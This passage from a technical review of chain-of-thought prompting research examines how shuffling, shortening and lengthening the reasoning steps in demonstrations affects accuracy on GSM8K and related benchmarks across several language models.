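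A mismatch between numbers and descriptions fits the results better. When Wang and colleagues replaced Leah's story with one about Patricia's hair but kept the numbers, accuracy was 32.8%, seven points higher than with Leah's own story shuffled. Patricia's hair is irrelevant to the question, but each number still matches its description, since 74 is the length her hair must reach and 39 is how much it still has to grow. Text-davinci-003 also did better with irrelevant wording (51.8%) than with shuffled wording (41.9%), but PaLM did not (20.4% and 21.9%).

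The way the losses combine also suggests that the pairing of numbers with descriptions matters. Shuffling the numbers lowered the score by 12.7 points and shuffling the wording lowered it by 22.7, but shuffling both lowered it by only 25.4, well below the sum of 35.4. With irrelevant numbers and irrelevant wording, the joint loss was close to the sum of the separate losses. The smaller joint loss from shuffling makes sense if the model relies on each number matching its description, because one shuffle already breaks most of the matches.

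The pairing can't be the only cause, however, because shuffling the numbers also broke it but did only about half as much damage as shuffling the wording. One possible reason is that the shuffled wording has a pattern that is easy to copy. All eight rationales open with a sentence that belongs later, beginning with "Then", "After", "Now" or "So". The shuffled numbers share no such pattern.

If the model copies such an opening, such as "Now she has", it may have to state the final amount before working it out. This would be a real effect of order, similar to that of putting the reasoning after the answer, which brought LaMDA almost no benefit. The low score with shuffled wording may therefore come partly from mismatched numbers and partly from solutions that state the result first.

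Wang and colleagues didn't test the last version in the table, which could separate the two causes. Its sentences are in the same order as in the version with shuffled wording, but each sentence keeps its own numbers. A score near 48.5% would suggest that mismatched numbers caused most of the loss, while a score near 25.8% would suggest that the order of the sentences did.

### Moving whole sentences

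Mishra and Thakkar came closest to that test, also with text-davinci-002. They found that moving sentences did less harm than changing the values in the rationales, and made little difference on questions about dates. Their version keeps the pairing, so this supports the view that the pairing matters more than the order. But they published the accuracies only as charts, and their scores were noisy enough to hide a moderate loss.

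They also noticed, but didn't count, many solutions that kept the demonstrations' faulty pattern and still reached the right answer. In their example of a copied wrong order, the question says that today is the last day of the first quarter of 2008 and asks for the date a week ago. The model first wrote that a week ago was 03/24/2008, then that today is 03/31/2008, and then gave 03/24/2008 as its answer. The logical order would be to establish today's date and then subtract seven days.

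So the model can copy the wrong order without doing worse, at least on an easy problem. It must have worked out both today's date and the subtraction before writing either down, which may not be feasible for a longer problem.

Misordered rationales lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy at reversing short lists of words, a task it could do almost perfectly with standard prompting. Rationales could hardly improve on that, so the misordered ones probably interfered with something the model could already do.

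### Why order could matter to a model that writes left to right

A language model writes one token at a time and can't change earlier ones. Each new token can draw on all the text before it, so later steps can use any result already written. If a step needs a result that hasn't been written yet, the model has to work it out internally, with the limited computation it does for each token.

Suppose that Leah and her sister also pack their remaining chocolates into three equal boxes, and the question asks how many go in each. The solution now takes three steps, and each one uses the result of the step before:

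| Line | Correct order | Results missing from the page | Reverse order | Results missing from the page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32 + 42 = 74 | None | 39 / 3 = 13 | 74 and 39 |
| 2 | 74 − 35 = 39 | None | 74 − 35 = 39 | 74 |
| 3 | 39 / 3 = 13 | None | 32 + 42 = 74 | None |

Writing the steps in the correct order lets the model do one calculation at a time. If the steps are reversed, it has to solve the whole problem before it finishes the first line, so the later lines can't help it reach the answer, even if they are all correct.

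The difficulty grows with the number of steps. If a solution has n steps and each depends on the one before, only one of the n! possible orders works, which is one in two for two steps, one in six for three and one in 120 for five. In a random order, any step is equally likely to come first. If step k comes first, it depends on k − 1 results that the model hasn't written yet. On average, the first line is therefore missing (n − 1)/2 results, which is 0.5 for a two-step solution and 3.5 for an eight-step one.

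All of this applies to the solution the model writes, not directly to the demonstrations it reads. Every step of a demonstration is already in the prompt, so the model can use the steps in any order. A shuffled demonstration would cause this problem only if the model copied its order, as it did in the date question.

#### Evidence from reordered questions

Experiments on the order of facts in a question support the argument, because models tend to use facts in the order they read them. In one of Chen, Chi and colleagues' reordered problems, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills and then loses 10 bills on the way home, but the question mentions the loss last. The correct solution subtracts the 10 bills from the original 50 and gives 240 five-dollar bills. A model instead worked through the sentences in order, subtracted the 10 bills at the end and answered 290.

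Chen, Chi and colleagues found the same tendency in logic puzzles that listed 12 rules, all of which the proof needed. GPT-4-turbo wrote a correct proof for 96.5% of the puzzles when the rules came in the order of the proof, and for 76.0% to 84.5% in the other orders. It relied on a fact it hadn't proved in 1.5% of the puzzles when the rules were in proof order, and in 10.0% to 12.5% otherwise. They explain that models tend to apply the next rule on the list even when they haven't yet proved the facts it requires.

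Order matters even more when a model can't write down its steps. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) describes models trained to solve arithmetic problems without written reasoning. Models trained with the facts in a fixed order solved nearly all of the problems, while those trained with shuffled facts solved only about 40% of the problems that took five steps. A model that has to write its last step first has a similar difficulty, because it has no written results to rely on yet.

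Models that cope well with reordered facts still seem to keep track of the order. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) gave 16 small models lists of facts such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 in 50 different orders, and asked for values such as G(F(3)). The more accurate models tended to have internal representations that separated the orders more clearly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86. The weakest correlation, for three-step problems, was no longer statistically significant after Tao controlled for model size. The correlations also don't show that representing the order helps a model to answer.

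### Why short demonstrations are a weak test

Wang and colleagues' demonstrations are unlikely to reveal such an effect. Three of the eight contain only one calculation, so they have no order to change, and the other five contain two. When the researchers shuffled the numbers, the two calculations changed places in only two demonstrations, those about Shawn's toys and the lost golf balls. In the one about Leah, 74 − 35 still comes after 32 + 42.

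The shuffle mostly moved numbers given in the question. The model can read these numbers there, so a rationale that repeats them late does not harm the calculation. The 12.7-point loss from shuffled numbers is therefore very weak evidence of what happens when a demonstration uses a result before deriving it.

Many of Mishra and Thakkar's problems were also short, including most of those from MAWPS. When a problem takes only one or two steps, a model can often do the missing calculation internally, so a mild effect on short problems doesn't rule out a large one on longer problems. If the left-to-right argument is right, the effect should grow with the number of steps in the test question. Wang and colleagues published a breakdown by number of steps only for the invalid demonstrations.

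A stronger test would use demonstrations with at least four dependent steps and reorder whole steps. It would also use a procedure unfamiliar to the model, because the model could put the steps of a familiar one back in order by itself.

### Shuffled reasoning in newer models

Recent work rarely tests shuffled steps in a prompt separately from other changes. *EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes shuffled steps in its noisy demonstrations but groups them with deleted and repeated steps. Shuffling would probably do little harm to current models on familiar math problems, since Qwen2.5 models coped with Cheng and colleagues' blanked-out demonstrations.

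Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* that fine-tuning models on solutions with shuffled steps lowered accuracy by about four points. This result concerns the order of steps in training data, not in prompts. Shuffled training steps also lowered accuracy in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, but reordered steps mostly raised it on the logic problems in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025).

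In the most informative recent experiment, models read shuffled reasoning instead of imitating it. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three open models write out their reasoning ten times for each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a high-school math competition. They then shuffled the lines of the reasoning, gave it back to the same model and made it answer immediately. OLMo 3.1 scored 78.0% with the lines in either the original or the shuffled order. Shuffling changed GPT-OSS-120B's score from 91.3% to 90.9% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 88.7% to 89.7%.

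Finished reasoning usually contains the answer, often several times, so the models may simply have looked it up. To check this, the researchers hid the answer wherever it appeared in GPT-OSS's reasoning. They also tried hiding all the letters, which left only digits and symbols. In percent correct:

| What GPT-OSS could read | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 91.3 | 90.9 |
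| Everything except the answer | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| Everything except the letters | 96.0 | 90.6 |
| Neither the answer nor the letters | 68.1 | 51.8 |

When the words were kept, shuffling the steps lowered the score by at most two points, even when the model couldn't look up the answer. When both the words and the answer were hidden, shuffling lowered it by 16.3 points. Words and order therefore seem to be partly interchangeable. If the words in a line describe its numbers, the model can connect it to the other lines wherever it appears, but without the words it has to rely more on position. This agrees with the results on Leah's chocolates, where most of the drop came from numbers with the wrong descriptions.

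The comparison with demonstrations is limited because the shuffled reasoning was about the test question itself. Long reasoning of this kind also repeats its intermediate results, so a shuffled copy may still give many of them before they are needed. And the model didn't have to write any steps itself, which is when the wrong order should cause problems according to the left-to-right argument.

Shuffling also has little effect on how models rate finished reasoning. A system can have a model write several solutions and keep the one it is most confident in, as measured by the probabilities it assigns to the words. According to *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026), this method selects correct answers about as often when the sentences of each solution are shuffled. The probabilities evidently depend more on whether individual sentences read well than on whether each follows from the last.

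Shuffling reduced accuracy more on programming problems. When Chen, Liao and colleagues shuffled the lines of the reasoning for these problems, accuracy fell by 9.6 points for OLMo, 6.9 for GPT-OSS and 2.5 for DeepSeek. These figures conflict with their summary, which gives the loss from shuffled lines as under half a point in every domain. Reasoning about a program often includes drafts of the code, and reordering lines of code usually changes what the code does or stops it from working.

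## Whether more or longer steps help

Steps that come in the right order can still be few or many, brief or wordy. Most studies of length have found that longer demonstrations raise accuracy, at least in models from 2022 and 2023. But "longer" can mean four different things:

| What gets longer | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The number of steps | Leah's solution gains a line that checks the answer: 39 + 35 = 74 |
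| The words in each step | "32 + 42 = 74" becomes "Leah had 32 and her sister had 42, so together they had 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates" |
| The demonstrated problem | A problem that needs nine calculations replaces Leah's, which needs two |
| The model's own output | The demonstration stays the same, but the prompt asks the model to write more steps |

The number of steps in an example, the difficulty of its problem and the length of the model's own solution usually change together, because harder problems need more steps and a model given long solutions tends to write long ones. An experiment that changes all three at once can't show which one helped.

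### Choosing demonstrations with many steps

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, proposed a simple rule for choosing demonstrations: take the eight training problems whose solutions have the most steps. They counted each line of a solution as one step. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 2.8 for randomly chosen ones and 3.4 for Wei and colleagues' hand-written set. MultiArith has no written solutions, so they took its eight longest questions and wrote the solutions themselves. MathQA is a larger and less carefully annotated set of math problems. In percent correct:

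| Model and benchmark | Hand-written | Random | Most steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text-davinci-002, GSM8K | 48.1 | 49.7 | 55.4 |
| Codex, GSM8K | 61.0 | 60.4 | 66.6 |
| text-davinci-002, MultiArith | 90.8 | 89.5 | 94.2 |
| Codex, MultiArith | 95.8 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| text-davinci-002, MathQA | 30.1 | 34.8 | 36.0 |
| Codex, MathQA | 29.3 | 40.5 | 47.3 |

The random demonstrations are the fairer baseline because they come from the same training set as the long ones, while the hand-written set comes from none of these benchmarks. On MathQA, Codex scores 18 points higher with long demonstrations than with the hand-written set, but random MathQA demonstrations account for 11 of those points. On GSM8K, the gain from long demonstrations over random ones is about six points for both models, or roughly three standard errors.

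Weaker models gained nothing. Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 21.0% on GSM8K with either random or long demonstrations.

#### Steps, characters and difficulty

A prompt with longer solutions also has more total steps and more text. Fu and colleagues tried to separate these factors with three further prompts, which they compared on 200 validation questions per benchmark. The design below is for GSM8K, and the MathQA prompts followed the same plan with fewer steps.

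| Prompt | Demonstrations × steps | Characters per step | GSM8K (%) | MathQA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most steps | 8 × 9 | 74 | 58.5 | 42.5 |
| More but easier demonstrations | 24 × 3 | Not reported | 51.0 | 37.5 |
| Longest prompt | 8 × about 7 | 112 | 57.0 | 31.0 |
| Shorter steps | 8 × 9 | 36 | 51.0 | 30.5 |

Spreading the same 72 steps over 24 easy problems lowered accuracy on both benchmarks, so the total number of steps doesn't seem to be what helps. The longest prompt had 50% more text than the one with the most steps, but did no better on GSM8K and much worse on MathQA. The researchers concluded that the number of steps per demonstration matters most, provided the steps aren't too short.

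Halving the characters per step lowered the GSM8K score by 7.5 points, exactly as much as cutting each demonstration from nine steps to three. This suggests that the words in a step matter about as much as the number of steps. With only 200 questions, though, a 7.5-point gap is about one and a half standard errors if the two scores are independent. The gaps of 11.5 and 12 points on MathQA are more convincing.

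The longest prompt is also a weaker control than it looks. Its steps contain about 6,600 characters (59 × 112), against 5,300 (72 × 74) in the other prompt. That accounts for only 1,300 of the 4,200 extra characters, and most of the rest must be in the questions. So the comparison mainly shows that longer questions don't help, and few people would have expected them to.

A more basic limitation is that Fu and colleagues used different problems in each prompt in the table and never solved the same problem at two lengths. The problems with nine-step solutions are harder than those with three-step solutions, so the number of steps and the difficulty rise together. Their results support choosing hard problems with full solutions as demonstrations, but don't show that lengthening an easy solution would help.

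The paper is also inconsistent about which test questions benefited from long demonstrations. According to the text, they helped most on questions with few steps and made little difference on hard ones. According to the caption of the accompanying chart, short demonstrations did better on GSM8K questions of up to three steps, and long ones did better on the rest.

A later attempt to separate length from difficulty used training data rather than prompts. *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training on longer solutions improved models even when the problems weren't especially hard.

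### Adding steps to the same problems

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, kept the demonstrated problems and lengthened their solutions, which removes the confound with difficulty. They had GPT-4 rewrite each solution to include up to six extra steps of five kinds:

- explaining the important words in the question
- reading the question again
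- repeating the current state, such as which side of a coin is up
- checking the answer
- writing an equation

They counted each as one added step, regardless of its length. In one demonstration, Mark has $85 and buys ten books at $5 each. The longer solution repeats the question, then includes a plan to look for information about money, and then subtracts 50 from 85.

The main tests used GPT-3.5 on eight datasets. Besides hand-written demonstrations, they lengthened automatic ones, whose solutions a model had written itself. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge, and the last two rows are the letter-joining and coin-flipping tasks. In percent correct:

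| Dataset | Hand-written | With added steps | Automatic | With added steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiArith | 93.5 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 97.2 |
| GSM8K | 64.7 | 70.1 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| AQuA | 55.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| SingleEq | 92.1 | 89.0 | 92.0 | 92.7 |
| SVAMP | 82.3 | 85.2 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| StrategyQA | 65.3 | 68.9 | 65.3 | 70.3 |
| Last letters | 75.0 | 77.8 | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| Coin flips | 92.7 | 97.3 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

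Accuracy rose in 13 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13 points. The average change was 3.4 points for the hand-written demonstrations and 3.3 for the automatic ones.

These averages are probably somewhat too high, because Jin and colleagues reported each dataset's score at whichever number of added steps worked best, apparently judged on the same test questions. If six versions of a prompt were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 1.3 standard errors above the average. On AQuA's 254 questions, that could be as much as four points. The true figure is smaller, because all the versions were tested on the same questions and their errors are therefore not independent, but it could still account for much of a three-point gain. This effect can't explain the 13-point gain on GSM8K.

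They describe the relation between steps and accuracy as linear and report that accuracy improved on every dataset as they added up to six steps. But in their table, SingleEq lost 3.1 points with the hand-written demonstrations, even at its best number of added steps. Its problems are short, so extra steps add little and give the model more chances to make mistakes.

They also compared models on GSM8K. Text-davinci-002, the weakest of the three, gained the most from the added steps, and GPT-4 was the most tolerant of them.

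#### Length or useful operations

Jin and colleagues tried to add steps without adding information, so that only length would change. But the added steps also contribute to solving the problems. Repeating which side of the coin is up after each person's turn gives the model a running result to work from. Writing an equation is part of solving the problem. In the letter-joining demonstration, the solution includes a statement that four names must give four letters, which the model can use to catch an omission.

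On StrategyQA, explaining the words in a question also adds facts. One demonstration asks whether someone in Tokyo could take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The added step explains that Tokyo is in Japan and the museum is in New York, which nearly answers the question. Learning to recall relevant facts before answering is more useful to a model than learning to write at length.

Steps with no such use lower accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues lengthened base-9 solutions from eight steps to fourteen by adding irrelevant facts, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 20 points. If length alone helped, the longer demonstrations should have raised accuracy.

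#### Length or accuracy

Jin and colleagues also concluded that the length of the reasoning matters more than whether it is correct, based on prompts in which every demonstration contained one error. In the arithmetic version, Joan has 10 books and Tom has 38. The solution contains the false equation 10 + 8 = 48, but the next line correctly gives their total as 10 + 38 = 48.

Accuracy on arithmetic hardly changed, which isn't surprising, because the wrong equation contains a single wrong number, its total is right, and the correct sum follows immediately. The error could pass for a typo. When Ye and colleagues used false sums that led to a wrong final answer, text-davinci-002 did worse than with standard prompting. Jin and colleagues themselves found that one error often broke the whole chain of reasoning on tasks like coin flipping, where each step depends on the last. So their arithmetic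 experiment shows that GPT-3.5 tolerates a small error that the demonstration then corrects. It doesn't compare the effects of length and accuracy, which would require long wrong solutions and short correct ones.

A second experiment changed the numbers in the demonstrations much more thoroughly. In one altered example, Wendy uploads 66 pictures but puts 89 of them in one album, and the solution then subtracts 27 from 54 and gets 12. GPT-3.5 lost only 2.6 points on GSM8K with the altered hand-written demonstrations and 2.3 with the altered automatic ones. With the added steps, it lost 0.5 and 3.6 points respectively. Text-davinci-002 had lost 21 points when Wang and colleagues gave it irrelevant numbers.

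The changes had about as little effect on accuracy with the short demonstrations as with the long ones, so length doesn't explain the result. Jin and colleagues nevertheless took it as further evidence that length is what matters. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 depended little on the content of its demonstrations. Without any, it scored 64.1% on GSM8K when told to think step by step, within two points of its score with either unaltered set.

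#### Asking for more steps

Jin and colleagues also tested a prompt with no demonstrations, extending the usual instruction to "Let's think step by step, you must think more steps". GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose from 64.1% to 76.1%, six points above its score with the lengthened hand-written demonstrations and within three points of its score with the lengthened automatically generated ones.

Across the eight datasets, the extra words raised accuracy by 5.1 points on average, more than adding steps to either set of demonstrations did. Accuracy rose by 14.3 points on StrategyQA but didn't change on SingleEq, SVAMP or the letter task. On SingleEq and SVAMP, the averages with and without the extra words match to two decimal places, which would be unlikely for two different prompts.

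Still, the GSM8K result suggests that long demonstrations help largely by making the model write more. Fu and colleagues' findings are consistent with this, since Codex wrote solutions with more steps when the demonstrations had more steps. An instruction can have the same effect with fewer tokens.

### Shortening the demonstrations

If longer demonstrations help because of what their steps do, cutting words but keeping every step should not hurt performance much. The results depend on what the researchers cut.

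Jin and colleagues randomly picked two consecutive sentences in a solution and had GPT-4 merge them without losing information. They report that accuracy dropped to about the level of "the zero-shot method", but they published the scores only as a chart. The phrase could mean either of their two zero-shot baselines, which scored 30.4% on GSM8K with a prompt for a direct answer and 64.1% with the instruction to think step by step. If they mean the second, the merged demonstrations did only a point or two worse than the originals, and the main finding is again that GPT-3.5 hardly needed the demonstrations.

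Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought*, found that fewer steps can even be better if each step does more. They tested GPT-3.5 on BigGSM, a harder benchmark related to GSM8K, with larger numbers and longer solutions. In one of their demonstrations, Leo spends 25 minutes on the first part of an assignment and twice as long on the second, and finishes all three parts in two hours. The solution finds the time for the third part in two lines, 25 + 25 × 2 = 75 and then 60 × 2 − 75 = 45.

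| Prompt (BigGSM, GPT-3.5) | Accuracy (%) | Tokens in the prompt | Tokens in the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary demonstrations | 57.0 | 780 | 97 |
| Demonstrations with more steps | 59.8 | 1,111 | 132 |
| Fewer, fuller steps, plus an instruction | 64.4 | 614 | 95 |

The shortest prompt did best, and the model's output was no longer than with ordinary demonstrations, so the amount of output can't fully explain the effect of demonstrations. But the prompt also included an instruction to do as many operations as possible in each step, up to five, and to keep multiplications below 150,000. Chen, Qin and colleagues didn't test the instruction and the demonstrations separately, so either could have produced the gain.

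#### Five words per step

Another way to shorten a solution is to keep all its steps and cut the words. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, asked models to write at most five words per step and gave them demonstrations in that style. If Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some away and has 12 left, the entire draft is 20 − x = 12; x = 20 − 12 = 8. On GSM8K, in percent correct:

| Model and prompt | Answer only | Full steps | Short steps | Share of the gain retained |
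| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, with demonstrations | 53.3 | 95.4 | 91.1 | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with demonstrations | 64.6 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 86% |
| GPT-4o, instruction only | 56.9 | 94.8 | 84.4 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instruction only | 61.9 | 90.4 | 65.5 | 13% |

With demonstrations, both models kept most of the gain while writing about 40 tokens instead of about 200. They still lost just over four points, which is well outside sampling error, so the omitted words helped somewhat, even for two of the best models of 2024. Smaller models lost more. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 59.1% to 43.1%, keeping only 69% of its gain.

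These drafts look much like the equation-only demonstrations that gave LaMDA no benefit on GSM8K. But the models using them are far stronger than LaMDA, and a draft can have as many steps as the problem needs, so the model doesn't have to fit everything into one equation.

The last two rows of the table show that demonstrations can help much more than instructions alone. When Claude was told to be brief but given no examples, it did little better than when it answered directly. With demonstrations, it scored 26 points higher and used 40 tokens instead of 74. Xu and colleagues suggest that models need examples of this terse style because they rarely see it in training. For ordinary step-by-step reasoning, demonstrations added only 5.4 points for Claude and 0.6 for GPT-4o. Demonstrations thus seem to be most valuable when they show a format that the model wouldn't produce well by itself.

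*ThinkLog* (2026) used demonstrations with reasoning to help models write log statements, the messages a program records as it runs. Cutting the demonstrated reasoning from an average of 328 tokens to 100 or fewer made little difference, but cutting it to 50 or fewer clearly made the messages worse.

Short demonstrations can also help a model finish its answer within a token limit. In *GRAD* (2025), which trains a model to write demonstrations for each question, the target model could write at most 256 tokens. With retrieved demonstrations, it often reached that limit before finishing. GRAD's shorter demonstrations led to shorter answers, and fewer were cut off.

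### Whether a longer output is better

Long demonstrations may work by lengthening the output, which raises the question of whether longer outputs are more accurate. Simply comparing long and short outputs is misleading, because models write more when they have difficulty with a problem. For example, in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) found a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy for Qwen3-4B, meaning that longer outputs tended to be wrong more often. The correlation nearly disappeared when they compared outputs that followed the same plan.

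To make that comparison, they had each model answer each question many times, then paired a short answer with one at least one and a half times as long. They kept only pairs that another model judged to use the same approach. They did this for 25 models on 500 MATH problems, and for about half the models on GSM8K.

Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, accuracy was 0.5 points lower with the longer version, with a 95% interval from 1.0 points lower to no difference. Longer answers raised accuracy by 1.9 points for a family of small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On GSM8K, they also helped some models without reasoning training, including Mistral 7B, which gained 7.9 points. This fits the older results, because the models that gained from longer demonstrations in 2022 and 2023 also had no reasoning training.

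Wang and Reid also found that checking was more common in the long answers that beat their short partners than in those that lost to them, both among the DeepSeek-trained models and among the other reasoning models. Elaboration and restatement were no more common in the winning long answers. These results favour checking the answer over rereading the question, two of the five kinds of step that Jin and colleagues added.

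In a second experiment, they rewrote reasoning about the test question into a concise version and a wordy version with the same calculations. They masked the numbers so that the model couldn't copy the answer, then had it finish the problem. The wordy version did better in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by one to four points. This count is generous because it includes combinations where the gain appeared under only one of their two methods for checking that the versions matched.

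A further test padded the concise version with fluent text without reasoning. Across six models, this changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Real explanation of about the same length gave accuracy 2 to 25 points higher than the padding did. The padding is a better test of extra tokens than Wei and colleagues' dots, because it was ordinary prose and about as long as the real explanation.

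These results don't measure the effect of demonstrations directly, since the reasoning was always about the test question. But they undermine the idea that a demonstration helps simply by making the model write more, because the content of the extra text seems to matter.

### Where accuracy stops rising

Accuracy rises with the number of steps only up to a point, which comes at more steps for harder problems and at fewer steps for stronger models.

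Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, explain this with a simple model. Suppose a solution has N steps. In each step, the model chooses the wrong calculation with probability σ and makes a mistake in the calculation with probability E. The chance that every step is right is then

accuracy = [(1 − σ) × (1 − E)]^N

More steps make each calculation smaller, so E falls. But each new step is another chance to choose wrongly, so beyond some point extra steps cause more errors than they prevent.

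Take a sum with 12 additions, and let σ be 2%. For a weaker model, let E be 0.2% times the square of the number of additions in the step. For a stronger one, let it be a quarter of that. These error rates are invented, but they show how the best length moves:

| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model, accuracy (%) | 70 | 83 | 85 | 86 | 84 | 77 |
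| Stronger model, accuracy (%) | 91 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 88 | 78 |

The weaker model does best with four steps and the stronger one with two. With 12 steps they score almost the same, because each step is a single addition and the stronger model's skill at calculation gives it little advantage.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in small models that they trained on sums, where they could set the number of steps. For sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with five steps, 94% with eight, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. This is good evidence that length itself causes the decline, because the models didn't choose how many steps to use.

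For ordinary models, they collected 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard MATH problems. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to four for the 72-billion-parameter version. Across 100 problems, the best solutions tended to be longer for problems that were harder for the smallest model, with a correlation of 0.57. These figures are rougher than the ones for sums, because 30 problems is a small sample and a solution may be long only because the attempt was already going badly, which is the problem Wang and Reid found. The exact step counts therefore aren't reliable targets for writing demonstrations.

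Other studies found trends in the same direction. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning converged during training to a length that rose steadily from GSM8K through the five levels of MATH. Within each family of models, the larger ones converged to shorter reasoning. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) adds that each question seems to have a minimum number of tokens, below which a model tends to fail and above which it tends to succeed, however the prompt asks for brevity.

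For demonstrations, the best evidence of a turning point comes from Chen, Qin and colleagues, who plotted scores published by Fu and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues against the number of demonstrated steps. As the steps increased, accuracy rose and then fell on GSM8K but declined gradually on SingleEq. The scores come from different prompts and set-ups, so the curves can't give a precise optimum, but they fit the view that a demonstration should have about as many steps as the problems it is meant to help solve.

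The advice to prefer long reasoning has also reversed for the solutions a model generates. Fu and colleagues sampled 50 solutions per question and took the most common answer. Counting only the 30 to 40 solutions with the most steps slightly raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K, from 71.5% to 72.6%. But with reasoning models on math benchmarks, *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the shortest of several attempts at a question was more accurate than a random one by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average, depending on the model, and that the longest was less accurate than a random one.

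Part of the reason is that these models often don't stop when they should. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that they frequently reach the right answer and then reason their way to a wrong one. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy peaked at a medium length in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Longer reasoning made individual answers more scattered, but the most common answer over many attempts kept getting more accurate.

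## How the effects change with stronger models

Like the best length, the effects of other features depend on the model. Wang and colleagues ran all seven of their ablations on three models besides text-davinci-002 and got very different results. Making both the numbers and the wording irrelevant removed almost all the benefit of demonstrations on text-davinci-003 but none of it on Flan-PaLM.

### Seven ablations on four models

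The table gives the percentage of GSM8K questions each model solved and, in brackets, the share of the gain retained. The models are ordered by their scores with intact demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | PaLM | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prompting | 15.0 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Intact | 37.0 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid steps | 31.8 (76%) | 39.5 (73%) | 51.5 (92%) | 64.4 (101%) |
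| Numbers shuffled | 33.5 (84%) | 35.8 (62%) | 50.4 (90%) | 65.8 (105%) |
| Wording shuffled | 21.9 (31%) | 25.8 (31%) | 41.9 (68%) | 63.9 (100%) |
| Both shuffled | 24.1 (41%) | 23.1 (23%) | 31.0 (40%) | 64.2 (101%) |
| Irrelevant numbers | 21.2 (28%) | 27.5 (37%) | 47.2 (81%) | 64.6 (102%) |
| Irrelevant wording | 20.4 (25%) | 32.8 (53%) | 51.8 (93%) | 64.9 (103%) |
| Both irrelevant | 16.4 (6%) | 11.0 (−13%) | 16.2 (3%) | 64.5 (102%) |

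Text-davinci-003, an improved version of text-davinci-002, kept a larger share of its gain in every row. The difference between the two models was largest when only one part of the rationale was irrelevant.

The losses in percentage points show how differently the models combine the two kinds of relevance:

| Model | Irrelevant numbers | Irrelevant wording | Sum of the two | Both irrelevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
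| PaLM | 15.8 | 16.6 | 32.4 | 20.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 36.7 | 37.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 38.3 |

PaLM lost most of its gain when either the numbers or the wording became irrelevant, so changing both could remove little more. On text-davinci-003, the loss from changing both was almost four times the sum of the separate losses. This model mostly still addressed the question when a rationale about Patricia's hair used Leah's numbers, or when a rationale about Leah's chocolates used the wrong numbers. One connection between a question and its solution seems to have been enough. Testing numbers and wording only separately on this model would therefore have made it seem that relevance hardly matters.

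Accuracy also understates the harm from irrelevant numbers. Text-davinci-003's accuracy fell from 54.5 to 47.2, or 87% of the original, but its score for intermediate steps fell from 53.1 to 38.3, or 72%. It may sometimes have written unsuitable numbers and still given the right answer, as text-davinci-002 did in Mishra and Thakkar's example about Isabel's pictures.

#### Training rather than size

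Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which included worked solutions to arithmetic problems. The ablations lowered PaLM's score by up to 20.6 points, while Flan-PaLM scored between 63.8% and 65.8% with every version of the rationales, a range that sampling error could easily produce. The two models are the same size, so the additional training probably explains the difference.

The demonstrations still affected Flan-PaLM's score. It scored 21.8% when they contained only answers and at least 63.8% when they contained any rationale, even one about the wrong question with the wrong numbers. The presence of a rationale therefore mattered much more than its content. Wang and colleagues didn't test the model without demonstrations, so the rationales may have raised the score, or the bare answers may have stopped the model from reasoning as it otherwise would have.

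#### Factual questions

Text-davinci-003 was more robust on Bamboogle's factual questions than on GSM8K. When both the names and the wording in the demonstrations were irrelevant, its answer score on Bamboogle was 49.0, compared with 59.5 for intact demonstrations and 25.1 for standard prompting. It therefore kept 69% of the gain over standard prompting, compared with 3% on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Bamboogle being easier for this model. This fits their general view that the ablations reduce performance less when a model has more prior knowledge of the task.

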